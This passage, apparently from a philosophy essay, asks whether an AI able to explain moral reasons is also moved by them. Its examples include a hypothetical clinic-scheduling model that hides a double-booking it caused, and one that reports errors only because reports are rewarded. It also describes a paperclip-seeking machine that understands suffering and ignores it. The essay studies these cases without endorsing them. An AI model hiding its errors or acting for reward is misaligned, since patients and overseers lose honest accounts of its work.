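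Agreement of this kind can be shallow. A model might give the right answer about the sick neighbour because it has met many similar examples. Rewording the question tests its understanding better. We could ask whether it would be wrong to go, instead of whether it would be wrong to stay at home, or bury the promise among irrelevant details. If the model's verdict changed when only the wording had, we would have grounds to doubt that it was tracking the reasons it gave. If the verdict stayed the same through many such changes, the model would probably have the ability, but Helen would pass this test too.

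To learn about a model's goals, we would have to compare the reasons it gives with what it does when it has a task of its own. Suppose it advises people to admit mistakes that affect others, and while managing a clinic's appointments it finds that it has double-booked a patient. If it hides the error, it may be indifferent to its own advice, or it may not have recognized that the advice applied. If it reports the error, it may care about the patient, or it may have learned that people reward such reports. The second explanation would be less likely if it also reported errors when it had no reason to expect a reward. We would learn little from a single case, and even a long record of good behaviour would leave some doubt about what the model would do in situations unlike any in the record.

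People seem too ready to infer motive from ability. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants. In two preliminary studies, with 362 and 332 people, participants rated an AI comparable to current models, then read about a breakthrough that had rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality. Those who read that it had become more intelligent then rated it as more moral. They also rated it as more dangerous, so their opinion of it hadn't simply improved in every respect. Across the studies, people took a more intelligent machine to understand morality better and to be more motivated to act on it. These judgements were mostly about imaginary machines and don't show what real ones are like, but they suggest that many people would expect a machine that argued like Helen to keep its promises.

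### Lacking the reasons and lacking the motive

Helen differs from an agent that can't state moral reasons at all, such as a scheduling program that cancels the neighbour's lift because the car is due for a service. The program is narrow in its competence. It doesn't represent illness, fear or promises as mattering to anybody, though a better program might take them into account. It couldn't have detected these reasons, so it isn't failing to respond to reasons that its evidence makes available. It is arational about morality, even if we can criticise how it plans journeys.

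An agent can respond to a reason without being able to state it. Suppose Tom drives his neighbour to hospital every week. When someone asks him why, he shrugs and says that the man needed a lift. He couldn't explain why a promise binds anyone, but he responds to his neighbour's need, which is what matters here. Railton notes that people often find a moral intuition compelling without being able to give a satisfactory rationale for it. So an agent's inability to justify what it does is weak evidence that it has missed the reasons.

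Helen has the opposite combination. She understands everything about the situation that Tom does and can explain it much better. She is narrow only in what she counts as relevant when she decides what to do. If she judges that she has most reason to go but isn't at all moved to go, she is irrational on Scanlon's test. If she judges only that staying at home is wrong, her attitudes may be coherent. Williams would then say that she has no reason to go unless one of her existing motives supports it. Parfit would say that the neighbour's need gives her a reason to go, whatever she wants, and that she is irrational to ignore it when it is so clear to her.

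The same applies to a machine that writes excellent essays on cruelty but wants only paperclips. If people's suffering is a reason to stop, the machine has less excuse than the scheduling program, since it can describe the suffering in detail and explain why people think it matters. Its defender could not claim that it was unaware of the suffering, so he would have to deny that the suffering gives it any reason to stop.
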